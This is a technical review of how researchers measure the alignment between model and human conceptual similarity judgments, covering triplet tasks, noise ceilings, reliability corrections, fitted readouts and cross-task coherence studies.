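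Some answers don't fit the task, as when a model says that both options are equally similar, names something else or refuses. Suppose a model gives a usable answer to 80 of 100 anchored triplets and matches people on 72. Its accuracy is 90% if the researcher drops the other 20, 72% if they count as errors, and 82% on average if a coin toss decides them. Dropping them is reasonable when they are rare and look random. If a model's unusable answers fall mostly on the hard triplets, dropping them gives that model an easier test than the others. A paper should at least report how many answers were unusable.

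### Reasoning before answering

A researcher can tell the model to answer at once or let it reason first. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced position bias in almost all the models, which supports letting the model reason first.

However, reasoning before answering may also make a model's answers less like people's. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which models that reasoned step by step chose between gambles almost perfectly rationally, which people don't do. They also point to tasks where verbal reasoning makes both people and models perform worse. People in the THINGS experiment typically took under three seconds per triplet, so they can't have deliberated much. An immediate answer in both orders seems the closer match to judgments like those, and a second run that allows reasoning would show how much reasoning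 changes the answers.

### What predicted alignment in 77 models

Studdiford and colleagues studied 77 models with between 100 million and 42 billion parameters. They scored the embedding of each model's 35,000 answers against the human THINGS embedding by squared Procrustes correlation. They then examined which model properties were associated with higher scores, first one at a time and then together in a regression.

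| Property of the model | On its own | With the other properties held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions | Higher alignment | Higher (coefficient .13) |
| Width of the MLP blocks | r = .40 | Higher (.049) |
| Length of the hidden state | r = .54 | Higher (.048) |
| Maximum length of input | r = .35 | Higher (.042) |
| Number of attention heads | r = .52 | Lower (−.045) |
| Size of the attention heads | r = .30 | Not significant |
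| Number of parameters | r = .45 | Not significant |
| Amount of training text | r = .33 | Not significant |
| Training on images as well as text | No effect | Lower (−.102) |

Instruction training was the strongest predictor of alignment, and it was again a strong predictor when the researchers repeated the study with 213 emotion words. The regression doesn't support the abstract's claim that attention head size is also among the strongest predictors. The other results in the table warrant caution because large models tend to have more of everything. For example, the number of attention heads predicts higher alignment on its own but lower alignment once the other properties are in the regression, which often happens when predictors overlap. The link between training on images and lower alignment is based on only a few image-trained models.

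Instruction training may raise the score by bringing the model's concepts closer to people's, or only by making the model better at answering questions, so that the score reflects more of what it already knew. A study that reads only answers can't separate these explanations. Linhardt and colleagues read vectors from the models, which doesn't require asking a question, and instruction-trained Qwen-2.5 models also scored over ten points higher than pretrained ones. This suggests that better question answering doesn't fully explain the effect.

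The developers of three model families had released versions from several stages of training, which allows a more direct comparison. Across four models from these families, average alignment was .27 after pretraining, .33 after training on example answers and .37 after training on preferences between answers. Three of the four also had a final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, after which their average was .36. The changes varied a lot between models. Llama 3.1 8B fell from .36 to .30 after training on example answers and finished at .42, whereas OLMo 7B lost about a third of its score in the final stage.

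Alignment also depends on more than general ability. Across the models, it correlated at .74 with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and less with the other benchmarks. GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, but some open models with far lower benchmark scores matched people better than it did. FastText's fixed word vectors also matched people notably well.

### Millions of odd-one-out choices

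*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu et al., 2024) repeated the THINGS experiment with two models. ChatGPT-3.5 received the name and a short description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. Both models judged the 4.7 million triplets that people had judged, at a temperature of 0.01. The researchers took ChatGPT's choice from the first sentence of its reply and Gemini's from the word "left", "middle" or "right". When Gemini refused to answer because it classified an image as sensitive, the researchers replaced the image.

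They fitted a sparse positive similarity embedding to each set of choices and kept 66 dimensions to match the human embedding. They then tested each embedding by using it to predict held-out choices from the same source.

| Source of choices | Accuracy of the embedding | Noise ceiling | Accuracy in assigning objects to categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
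| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 87.1% |

The first column shows how well 66 dimensions summarise each source's own choices, so the similar figures for Gemini and people don't mean that the two agreed. The ceilings aren't comparable either, because the human one reflects disagreement between people, while a model's reflects how often it contradicted itself when given the same triplet 14 to 25 times. At a temperature of .01 a model should hardly ever contradict itself, so sampling noise can't easily explain ceilings as low as 65% and 74%.

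Comparing the dimensions gives more detail about how the models agree with people. Of each model's 66 dimensions, 31 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini correlated above .4 with a human dimension. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles. The models tended to divide categories more finely than people did, with separate dimensions for livestock or frozen treats. People had dimensions for red, white and black that neither model had.

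For ChatGPT, the missing colours are partly a result of the readout. It was given general definitions of the objects, while people saw a particular photograph of each. A definition of lipstick doesn't include the colour of the one in the picture. Du and colleagues report that descriptions of the individual images made the language model's choices more like people's. But Gemini was given the photographs and still had no dimension for a specific colour, so its choices seem to have depended less on colour than people's did.

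### Telling the model which similarity to use

The question "Which is most similar?" does not specify how to judge similarity. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested how models judge it without further instruction and whether a researcher can change that. They used 46 round objects, 25 artefacts and 21 fruits or vegetables, with objects of similar sizes in both groups. A person judging by kind should put an orange with a blueberry, while a person judging by size should put it with a baseball.

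People had judged these objects by kind and by size. Three models answered 2,500 anchored triplets after being told to judge by kind, told to judge by size, or given neither instruction. The table gives unsquared Procrustes correlations between the models' two-dimensional embeddings and people's.

| Instruction to the model | Human judgments | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
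| None | By kind | .72 | .71 | .79 |
| None | By size | .50 | .55 | .57 |
| Kind | By kind | .82 | .76 | .79 |
| Size | By size | .63 | .54 | .34 |

Without an instruction, all three models were closer to people's judgments of kind than to their judgments of size, so asking for kind changed little. Asking for size brought only the largest model closer to people's size judgments and moved Qwen further from them.

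Prompts were the most effective way to get correct answers about size, judged by the objects' real diameters, so the mismatch with people wasn't simply a failure to follow the instruction. A model can apparently answer correctly that a grapefruit is nearer in size to a softball than to a grape and still produce a different overall layout from people's. One possible reason is that people don't completely ignore kind when they judge size, so a model that ignored it would be more accurate but less human-like.

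The researchers also tried to redirect the models by changing their activations. In one method, they took the average hidden state for examples of the kind of judgment they wanted, subtracted the average for contrasting examples, and added the difference to the model's hidden states while it answered a neutral question. This and two related methods produced fewer correct answers than a plain instruction. All these results come from a single ordering of the items, so position effects could have contributed to the differences between models.

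The neutral rows matter most for alignment scores in general. A model asked an open question about similarity may answer mainly by kind, and its score will then depend on whether the people it is compared with did the same.

### Features, associations and reasons

In feature verification, the model answers yes or no to questions such as "Does a tiger have stripes?", and the researcher compares the resulting feature lists, as in studies of people. The main danger is a tendency to say yes. Suppose that, out of ten features, a tiger and a leopard have four each and share three, while a hammer has two others. The cosine similarities are .75 for tiger–leopard and 0 for tiger–hammer. If the model also says yes to the same three false features for all three items, the similarities rise to .86 and .51. The tiger and the hammer now look fairly similar only because of the model's mistakes. Including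 features that are plainly false of every item would expose this tendency.

Free association requires sampling the model at a high temperature or having access to its probabilities. The human data are counts over many people, who give different responses to the same cue. A model at a temperature near zero gives the same response every time, so a hundred samples for "cat" would yield only one word, and most pairs of cues would have no responses in common.

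Associations can also reveal things that direct questions don't. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 sorted words between the names Julia and Ben. It often put "home" and "wedding" with Julia and "management" and "salary" with Ben. When asked directly whether women are poor at management, it warned against stereotypes. Developers train models to be careful with such questions, so ratings and verbal reports about socially sensitive concepts may reflect that training more than associations do. This is much less of a concern for concepts such as tigers and hammers.

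Du and colleagues also asked both of their models to explain each answer after giving it. A model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the choice can't have influenced it and may be only a plausible story. A researcher could check the explanation by changing the property it cites. If the stated reason for pairing a tomato with a lipstick is that both are red, the researcher can describe the lipstick as brown and ask again. Another check would use Du and colleagues' method for finding the dimensions behind a choice, which removes one dimension at a time from the embedding to see which removal most changes the predicted answer. Accurate explanations should usually mention that dimension. Until a model passes a test like these, its reasons are better treated as another verbal report to compare with people's than as an account of how it chose.

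### Spatial arrangement

A search found no studies in which a language model arranged concepts by similarity. Studies that compare models with spatial arrangements, such as *Human alignment of neural network representations*, use arrangements made by people and compute the model's similarities from its vectors.

The task would be easy to set up, since the model could give each item a pair of coordinates and the distances between them would fill the matrix. The results would be harder to interpret, because a poor arrangement might come from trouble with coordinates rather than from the model's concepts. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), which tests how well text-only models compose two-dimensional layouts in code, has a useful control for this. The models also translate fully specified layouts, which shows how well they can express a layout they don't have to invent. A similarity study could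 likewise give the model a table of distances and ask it to place the items to match. If the model could do that but still put the wolf beside the hammer when it arranged the items without the table, trouble with coordinates would not explain the error.

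## Checking whether a difference between two scores is real

A model that matches people on 65% of anchored triplets and 55% of odd-one-out triplets seems to do better on the anchored ones. But guessing gets half of the anchored triplets right and only a third of the others, and the noise ceilings may differ too. To compare the two scores, a researcher can work out how far each lies between chance and its ceiling, the highest score a perfect model could reach:

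adjusted score = (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

If the ceiling is 85% for the anchored triplets and 67% for the odd-one-out triplets, the adjusted scores are .43 and .64, so the model does better on the odd-one-out task after all.

For a correlation, chance is 0, so the adjusted score is the correlation divided by its ceiling. An adjusted accuracy and an adjusted correlation are still different quantities, so a gap of a few hundredths between them means little, although comparing them can reveal a reversal like this one.

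Some statistics have a less obvious chance level. The squared Procrustes correlation is computed after rotating one set of points to fit the other, so even random points score above zero. A researcher can find the chance level by shuffling the item labels many times and averaging the resulting scores. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) used shuffling when measuring how consistently the dimensions of one vision model reappear in 161 others. The dimensions have no negative values, so even unrelated ones overlap somewhat. With chance set to 0, the most widely shared dimension scored .54, or 64% of the typical ceiling of .84, estimated from repeated runs on the same model.

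### Estimating the noise ceiling

For triplets, researchers estimate the ceiling by giving the same questions to many people. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used 1,000 THINGS triplets that 30 people had each judged. For each triplet, they compared each person's answer with the majority answer of the other 29. The two matched 67.8% of the time, which they took as the ceiling.

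Leaving the person out matters because otherwise their own answer counts toward the majority they are compared with. Suppose three people judge a triplet and answer A, A and B. The majority answer is A, which matches two of the three people, or 67%. If each person is compared only with the other two, the person who answered B never matches. For each person who answered A, the other two are tied between A and B, and breaking the tie at random gives a match half the time. The average is 33%. With 30 people per triplet, the two methods give nearly the same result.

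For similarity matrices, researchers usually report two bounds. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* describes the standard method. The lower bound is the average correlation between each participant's matrix and the mean matrix of all the others, and the upper bound uses the mean of everyone, including that participant. The upper bound is slightly too high because each person's own data are part of the mean (*Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones*). The lower bound is slightly too low because a mean of limited data is noisy.

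The ceiling can differ greatly between tasks. In the Leuven study of ratings and arrangements, two people's sports ratings typically correlated at about .57, and two people's sports arrangements at about .25. If every pair of people agreed to the same degree, 24 people would give these bounds:

| Sports | Lower bound | Upper bound | Correlation of a perfect model with individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
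| Ratings | .74 | .77 | .75 |
| Arrangements | .47 | .53 | .50 |

A model that correlates at .48 with individual arrangements is therefore close to perfect, while one that correlates at .60 with individual ratings has clear room for improvement.

The ceiling also has to fit the comparison. Averaging the 24 sports arrangements removes much of the noise, so a perfect model would correlate with the average at about .94. Dividing a model's correlation with the group average by the individual ceiling of .50 would make almost any model appear better than a human. The ceiling and the model's score should also be based on the same items. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* calculated its ceiling on the test sounds alone and plotted it beside the models' scores instead of dividing by it, so readers can see both.

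A model can reach the ceiling and still be wrong. According to Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, reaching it means that the data can't reject the model, and more data might reveal its remaining faults. Noisy judgments lower the ceiling, which makes it easier for a mediocre model to reach.

### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

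When both sets of data are noisy, a standard formula estimates how strongly they would correlate without the noise:

corrected r = r / √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets. If the noise in each set is independent of everything else, it shrinks the true correlation by a factor of √(R₁ × R₂), and dividing by that factor undoes the shrinkage. Here is the correction for the group averages of Verheyen and colleagues:

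| Category | Observed r | Reliability of ratings | Reliability of arrangements | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | .87 | .97 | .89 | .94 |
| Vegetables | .91 | .94 | .83 | 1.03 |
| Vehicles | .95 | .98 | .94 | .99 |
| Birds | .90 | .96 | .86 | .99 |

The observed correlation between the two methods is lower for birds than for vehicles. After correcting for noise, the methods agree equally well for both categories, because the difference came from noisier arrangements of birds. For sports, the corrected value still allows for a small real difference between the methods.

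The value of 1.03 for vegetables is impossible, since no correlation can exceed 1. Rounding doesn't explain it, because even the most favourable unrounded values give 1.02. The likely cause is sampling error, since the reliabilities were estimated from 24 people. A reliability of .88 instead of .83 for the arrangements would have brought the result down to 1.00. A corrected value above 1 is compatible with perfect agreement but doesn't prove it. A similar error in reliability could also put the .94 for sports off by several hundredths. A paper should report both the corrected and uncorrected correlations, each with a margin of error.

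Correcting for unreliability magnifies errors in the observed correlation more when reliabilities are low. With reliabilities of .4 and .5, an observed correlation of .30 rises to .67 after correction, and one of .35 rises to .78.

The correction can also show that a difference is too large for noise to explain. It raises the correlation between Richie and colleagues' averaged ratings and arrangements from .71 to less than .79, still below the 1 expected if noise were the only difference between them.

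A model's internal vectors are always the same for a given text, so their reliability is 1 and only the human reliability enters the formula. If a model correlates at .70 with both sets of vegetable judgments, the corrected correlations are .72 for the ratings and .77 for the arrangements. A model's sampled answers can vary from run to run, so researchers need to estimate the reliability of a behavioural reading separately, which they can do by asking the questions again.

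Verheyen and colleagues make clear that reliability here means agreement between different people. The correction therefore treats lasting differences between people as noise. It estimates how well a model matches the average of a very large group, which may differ from how well it matches any one member.

### Choosing the best layer without inflating the score

Picking a model's best layer on the test data inflates its score more when the model has more layers. Suppose two models match people on 60% of triplets at every layer, and each is tested on 200 triplets. Each layer's score then has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 65.6% on average in a model with 12 layers and 68.4% in a model with 80. The deeper model would look almost three points more human-like only because it has more layers to choose from. Similar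 errors in neighbouring layers shrink this bias but don't remove it.

After choosing the layer on half the items and scoring it on the other half, the researcher can swap the halves and average the two scores. The same rule applies to choosing a prompt, a distance measure or the number of dimensions.

It's important to hold out items, not just pairs or triplets, because a misplaced item affects every pair that contains it. If a layer misplaces the wolf, a random split of the pairs would put some wolf pairs in each half, so the halves would share the error. Splitting 30 items into two sets of 15 avoids this, but leaves only 105 pairs in each set and discards the 225 pairs that cross between them.

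Splitting by object discards an even larger share of the data when the judgments are triplets. To test readouts fitted to the THINGS judgments, *Human alignment of neural network representations* used two-thirds of the objects for fitting and the rest for testing. It could use only triplets whose three objects were all in the same set. Of 1.46 million judgments, this left about 433,000 for fitting and 54,000 for testing.

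For unfitted scores, the same study reported the better score from the last two layers of image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For other kinds of model, it used one layer chosen in advance. With this many triplets, luck adds almost nothing to the better score, but choosing between two layers still slightly favours the ImageNet classifiers. In classifiers trained in the standard way, the final layer matched people better when the readout was not fitted, but the second-to-last layer nearly always matched them better when it was.

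### Fitting a readout to human judgments

Ordinary cosine similarity gives every coordinate of a model's vectors the same weight, but people may give some features more weight than others. Suppose a model has one coordinate for redness and one for being food, with a tomato at (1, 1), a lipstick at (1, 0) and a lettuce at (0, 1). The tomato is equally similar to the other two. If people care more about food than colour, they will judge the tomato to be more similar to the lettuce, and the model's similarities will not match theirs even though it has the same two features.

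Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, proposed keeping a network's features and learning only their weights from human judgments. Later studies use a more flexible version, which replaces each vector x with Wx, where W is a square matrix of adjustable numbers. The similarity of items i and j is then

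s(i, j) = (Wxᵢ) · (Wxⱼ)

Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all the old ones. For vectors with 768 coordinates, W has about 590,000 entries. An algorithm adjusts these entries to give high probabilities to the choices people made, with a penalty that discourages large entries. The probabilities are computed with the same formula as in the sparse embedding of the THINGS judgments.

*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) fitted such matrices to odd-one-out choices and tested them on four sets of human data. The table shows results for two versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The first row gives choice accuracy and the others RSA correlations.

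| Human data | ResNet-50, original | ResNet-50, fitted | ViT-L/14, original | ViT-L/14, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS, held-out objects | 52.8% | 59.9% | 46.7% | 60.1% |
| Arrangements, first set | .386 | .650 | .355 | .638 |
| Arrangements, second set | .557 | .721 | .363 | .732 |
| Pairwise judgments | .364 | .701 | .260 | .688 |

Fitting the matrix raised ViT-L/14's adjusted score on THINGS from .39 to .79, given a ceiling of 67.2%. The gains on the other three sets are better evidence that the matrix reflects something general about people, because those judgments came from different tasks and weren't used in the fitting. As a control, the researchers fitted matrices to deliberately wrong choices, and these either left the vectors unchanged or made them much less useful.

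Fitting also removed most of the difference between the two models' scores. Before fitting, ResNet-50 matched people better on all four sets, by as much as .19 on the second set of arrangements. After fitting, the scores were within about .01 of each other on every set. A researcher who saw only the fitted scores would conclude that the models are equally human-like.

Fitting also changed ViT-L/14's vectors in ways that the fitted scores don't show. For each of 50,000 photographs, the researchers found the most similar other photograph according to the original vectors. After fitting, it was still the most similar only 12.2% of the time. The model's average accuracy at learning new categories from five examples each fell from 67.7% to 47.6%.

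Muttenthaler and colleagues then tried a gentler method, which penalises W for changing the similarities among nearby images. It kept the nearest neighbour for 76.3% of the photographs and raised accuracy on the five-example tests to 69.9%. But its alignment with people on THINGS was 60.05%, almost identical to the first method's 60.13%. Random THINGS triplets mostly compare objects from different categories, so a fit to them can distort the structure within categories while barely lowering the score.

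### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Researchers often treat the model that best predicts human judgments after fitting as the best account of how people represent things. Avitan and Golan tested this inference with simulated data, for which the right answer is known:

1. They fitted a full matrix W to the THINGS judgments for each of 20 vision models.
2. They picked one model and used its fitted version to generate artificial choices, with enough randomness to match the disagreement among people.
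3. They fitted all 20 models to these choices from scratch, including the model that had generated them.
4. They checked which model best predicted further choices about new images.

If the inference were sound, the model that generated the choices would usually win. The test was repeated 600 times for each amount of data. With a few thousand triplets, the right model won less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. With 100,000 triplets it won less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it won less than 80% of the time.

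Using smaller matrices of equal size for every model didn't help, so the extra adjustable numbers in larger models weren't the main problem. The errors also extended beyond near-identical models. With a larger set of 30 models, the winner was of the right general type (trained on labels, trained on images alone, or trained on images with text) only 73.7% of the time.

The main cause seems to be that fitting moves different models towards one geometry. Avitan and Golan compared each model's distances between objects, before and after fitting, with those of VICE, an embedding fitted directly to the human choices. Every model moved towards VICE. Models that started far from it changed a lot, and these were the ones that often predicted their own artificial choices less accurately than a rival did. This makes sense because those choices came from the reshaped vectors. A rival that already had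 a similar geometry needs less adjustment to predict the choices, so it can learn them more accurately from a limited sample. CLIP ResNet-50, which started close to VICE, was the most frequent false winner.

These recovery rates are specific to the 20 models and one task, and language models might be easier or harder to tell apart. The simulation also included the correct model among the candidates, whereas in real studies none of the candidates is the human mind. Since the method often picked the wrong model even when the right one was available, its choices deserve even less trust in real studies.

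There is still a good case for fitting. As Avitan and Golan acknowledge, even a model that processes images much as people do is unlikely to match their judgments without adjustment, and people themselves differ. An unfitted score penalises a model for using the wrong weights as well as for lacking the right features. Fitting is clearly the better choice for someone who only wants to predict human judgments, since it improved predictions for all kinds of models.

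Fitting is hardest to justify when the aim is to rank models. Avitan and Golan compared unfitted similarities with three kinds of fit: one weight per coordinate, a matrix that reduces the vectors to ten dimensions, and a full matrix. More flexible fits predicted people's responses better but made the models harder to tell apart. With the full matrix, several models came close to the human ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others.

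A fitted score is therefore good evidence that human-like similarities can be recovered from a model's vectors, but weak evidence that the model organises concepts as people do. Studies that compare models should also report the unfitted score. They could also test triplets on which the fitted models predict different answers, which should distinguish the models better than adding randomly chosen triplets would.

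### Training a model on human dimensions

Researchers can also use human judgments to retrain the model. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, did this with models that take both images and text, using the 66 dimensions of the human THINGS embedding. For each triplet, they found the dimension that most influenced the predicted human choice, using the same removal method as Du and colleagues. A language model then wrote a short rationale based on that dimension, and they trained the image-and-text models to produce the rationale followed by the human choice. The table shows odd-one-out accuracy on about 454,000 triplets left out of training. They give the ceiling as 68.7%.

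| Model | Untrained, immediate answer | Untrained, reasoning first | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

The trained models also reason before answering, so they should be compared with the middle column. Training added 3.4, 4.7 and 0.8 points, while letting the untrained models reason first added 12 to 18. Reasoning made these models' answers much more like people's, even though the people had answered quickly. Someone who compared the trained models with the untrained models' immediate answers would credit training with a gain that came mostly from the change of readout.

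The held-out triplets probably contain objects that also appear in the training triplets, since each of the 1,854 objects would appear about 130 times on average in 80,000 training triplets. The linear transformations passed a stricter test, because they predicted choices about new objects and carried over to arrangements.

E and colleagues looked for gains on several other measures. They built similarity matrices for 48 objects from the choices of people and of another model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Training raised the correlation between the human and model matrices from .73 to .81. This shows a closer match in overall structure, but on the same task.

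Brain scans provide a more independent test. The researchers measured how similar a model's hidden states were for different photographs, then compared those similarities with the similarities between each of four people's brain responses to the same photographs. They report that training significantly increased the match in all four people. However, before drawing the brain maps, they replaced every decrease with a value near zero because they judged the decreases to be tiny and due to noise. The maps therefore can't show where the match got worse, or whether the decreases were as small as the researchers say.

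Results on general benchmarks were mixed. All three Qwen3-VL models gained 3 to 4 points on MMMU, a test of university-level questions about images. On MMBench, a broader test of image understanding, the 8B model barely changed, the 4B model lost 1.6 points and the 30B model lost 3.6. The training data also included about 228,000 ordinary image-and-text examples, which may explain most of the MMMU gains, rather than the human dimensions.

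## Whether one model gives the same structure on different tasks

Researchers can measure a model's coherence across tasks by giving it several elicitation tasks on the same concepts and checking how closely the resulting similarity structures agree. If coherence is low, the model's alignment with people on one task is weak evidence of its alignment on another.

In 2023, Suresh and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 and two of Google's FLAN models give the same conceptual structure on different tasks. They concluded that concepts stay consistent across tasks in humans but not in the models. All three models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The paper's argument would matter for any language model, but the evidence for it is weaker than its title suggests.

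### Three tasks on the same 30 concepts

The concepts were the 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians described earlier. The human data came from three groups of people:

- **Features.** In Leuven, 1,003 Dutch-speaking participants had listed features for a larger set of concepts, and four raters had checked which features applied to which concepts. Suresh and colleagues counted a feature if at least one rater had accepted it.
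- **Anchored triplets.** The 3,600 judgments described earlier came from 18 American online workers. The embedding fitted to them predicted 75% of held-out choices, the same as the average agreement between participants.
- **Pairwise ratings.** Ten American online workers each rated all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

The structures from features and triplets shared 96% of their variation, as measured by squared Procrustes correlation. Features and ratings shared 84%, and triplets and ratings shared 72%. This agreement is impressive given that the data differed in language, country and decade as well as task.

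GPT-3 then did the same tasks. It listed features for each concept five times, which gave 580 different features after the researchers split up the phrases. It answered yes or no for each of the 17,400 combinations of concept and feature, judged the same triplets as the human participants, and rated the 435 pairs of concepts. The table shows the share of variation in each human structure that GPT-3's structures accounted for.

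| GPT-3's task | Human features | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's ratings also accounted for less than half the variation in its feature and triplet results. The FLAN models completed only the triplet and rating tasks, and FLAN-T5 XXL's ratings did not even separate living things from tools. When asked whether an alligator or a spanner was more similar to a shovel, both FLAN models chose the alligator.

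Suresh and colleagues use a theory of human memory to explain the contrast. In this theory, one conceptual "core" guides behaviour on many tasks and changes little with context. In a transformer, however, a new task prompt changes each word's vector. They infer that a language model may have no coherent core and organise its concepts differently for each task.

Having some models reason step by step before answering brought their structures closer to people's, but coherence increased in only some of these models and didn't approach the human level.

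### How much depends on the ratings

Three tasks give three pairwise comparisons, and two of them involve the ratings, so one bad task is enough to make most of a model's coherence scores low. The third comparison, between GPT-3's verified features and its triplets, gave 72%. This is well below the 96% for people on the same two tasks, but equal to the human figure for triplets and ratings.

GPT-3's two better tasks, features and triplets, shared 72% of their variation, roughly as much as two imperfect measurements of one human-like structure should. If each task reflected the human feature structure plus its own errors, unrelated to the other's, the shares of variation each has in common with the human structure would multiply, giving about .89 × .82 = .73. Using the human triplets or ratings as the reference gives .62 or .61. This rule is exact for ordinary correlations but only approximate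 here.

The paper's conclusion also understates how well the triplets matched the human data. It groups them with the structures that did not align with people, although they accounted for 69% to 82% of the variation in that data. GPT-3's triplets predicted human ratings nearly as well as people's own triplets did (69% versus 72%), and its verified features predicted them better than people's features did (89% versus 84%).

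The conclusion is easier to defend for the structure within each category, where the clusters from GPT-3's triplets looked very different from people's. Such differences barely change the squared Procrustes correlation, as in the six-item example. But this is true of the human scores too, so much of the 96% may show only that people kept tools apart from reptiles on both tasks. Computing coherence separately for the 15 tools and the 15 reptiles would be a much harder test for both people and models.

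GPT-3's similarity ratings were poor. A model without a core could produce this result, but so could a model that had trouble turning similarity into a number. GPT-3's ratings matched human ratings better than they matched the other human data, which suggests that the rating task itself affected them. GPT-3's ratings were also coarse. Suresh and colleagues report no repeated ratings, and a single rating from 1 to 7 can take only seven values, compared with 61 for an average over ten people.

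Repeating the ratings would have helped to separate the explanations. If two runs had disagreed, noise would explain at least part of the mismatch with the triplets. Close agreement would have meant that GPT-3 had a stable way of rating that differed from how it chose.

Results from later models make it more likely that GPT-3 failed the rating task because it had trouble with the scale. GPT-4o's ratings of rocks, for instance, predicted how people categorised them better than people's own ratings did, so not all language models give poor ratings. One failed task from 2023 is therefore weak evidence about how language models in general organise concepts, though GPT-3 itself may still have lacked a conceptual core that stayed the same across tasks.

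The argument from context is also incomplete, because a prompt can change every word's vector without changing which words are close together. In Xu and colleagues' study, adding examples to the prompt beyond 24 hardly changed the similarity matrix. This shows that dependence on context is compatible with a stable structure, but not that the structure would stay the same on a different task, since those prompts all asked for the same thing.

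### The features that GPT-3 affirmed

The verified features matched people best, but GPT-3 seems to have answered yes too often during verification. Each feature applied to an average of 1.4 concepts when GPT-3 listed features, and to an average of 13.5 of the 30 concepts after verification. GPT-3 answered yes for 7,845 of the 17,400 concept-feature pairs (45%).

For all those answers to be right, the average feature would have to apply to almost a whole category, or to many items in both. Some features, such as being a tool, are that general, but the lists also included injecting venom, changing colour and having a spout, which apply to very few of the items. GPT-3 had also listed wings as a feature of an anvil. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) found that models including versions of GPT-3 were biased towards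 answering "yes" when judging grammar, so a similar bias here would not be surprising.

The effect on the scores depends on which false features GPT-3 marked as true. If it answered yes equally often for every concept, all the similarities would rise by similar amounts. The later rescaling would remove much of that change, so the 89% could be a fair score.

More troublingly, the model may have falsely assigned concepts the features of other members of their category. Suppose a cobra and a gecko have four features each and share two, while a hammer has four others. The cosine similarity is .5 between the cobra and the gecko, and 0 between either animal and the hammer. If the model assigns all six reptile features to both animals, their similarity rises to 1 and their similarity to the hammer stays at 0. The model's answers then no longer distinguish a cobra from a gecko, but they separate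 reptiles from tools more strongly. On these 30 concepts, such errors could raise the agreement with people.

People could check a random sample of GPT-3's yes answers to see how many were false and whether the false ones clustered by category. Without that check, the 78% to 89% is good evidence that GPT-3's answers separated the two categories, but much weaker evidence that it knew which features each concept has. The human standard was also lenient, because a feature counted even if three of the four raters had rejected it.

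### A group or one person

All the human structures came from data pooled across several people, whereas GPT-3 is a single model. Pooling removes noise and personal differences that would lower one person's coherence.

In Verheyen and colleagues' Leuven study, individuals' ratings and arrangements correlated at only .27 to .51. Squaring the correlations puts them on a scale more like Suresh and colleagues' and gives 7% to 26% for individuals, compared with 76% to 90% for group averages. Judged against the group averages, an ordinary student would seem about as inconsistent across tasks as GPT-3.

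However, each individual figure compares two different students, so it doesn't measure anyone's coherence. The Leuven items also came from one category at a time, and people disagree more within a category. People seem to have agreed closely on the tools and reptiles, since Suresh and colleagues report a reliability of .98 for those ratings. If that figure describes the average of all ten raters, the Spearman–Brown formula implies a correlation of about .83 between two raters. If it describes pairs of raters, they agreed even more closely. Pooling therefore probably explains only part of the gap between people and GPT-3's ratings.

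Their data can't provide the missing individual baseline, because the three tasks had separate groups of participants and no one judged enough triplets for an individual embedding. Embedding 30 items in three dimensions takes about 440 judgments by the rule of n · d · log₂ n, but each person gave 200.

Whether to compare a model with a group or with individuals depends on the claim being tested. The group average is better for testing whether a model can stand in for typical human judgments. But a conceptual core is supposed to exist in a single mind, so the claim that people have one and a model lacks it should be tested against individuals who have done every task. Learning from text by millions of people doesn't guarantee that a language model's answers behave like an average of theirs, and running the model repeatedly averages out only its own randomness.

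There is also evidence that a group average can misrepresent its members. Colón and Rogers (2025), in *Finding motifs in mental representations of faces, places, and objects*, fitted a separate embedding to each person's triplet choices. The images varied in five controlled attributes, and the researchers tested which of these they could recover from the embeddings. The 41 people who judged faces fell into three groups. For one group, the researchers could recover a face's race, gender and age almost perfectly but did little better than chance on the setting and time of day. For another, they could recover the setting (91%) and time of day (82%) but were at chance for gender and age. An average of these two groups would give weight to all five attributes, which neither group did.

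Objects produced only two groups, and both relied heavily on the type and size of the object. Averaging may therefore do less harm for concepts like those in the 2023 study. Each embedding also used at most 500 different trials, fewer than the 800 that the same rule requires, so some of the apparent differences between people could be noise.

Another study of faces, *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026), tested whether personal differences help to predict new judgments. Predictions from a person's own fitted weights correlated with that person's judgments at .352 on average, compared with .302 for predictions for the population as a whole and .259 for predictions from another person's weights. People do seem to have structures of their own, but replacing the group with one randomly chosen person would be a poor solution, because the average predicted a person better than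 another individual did.

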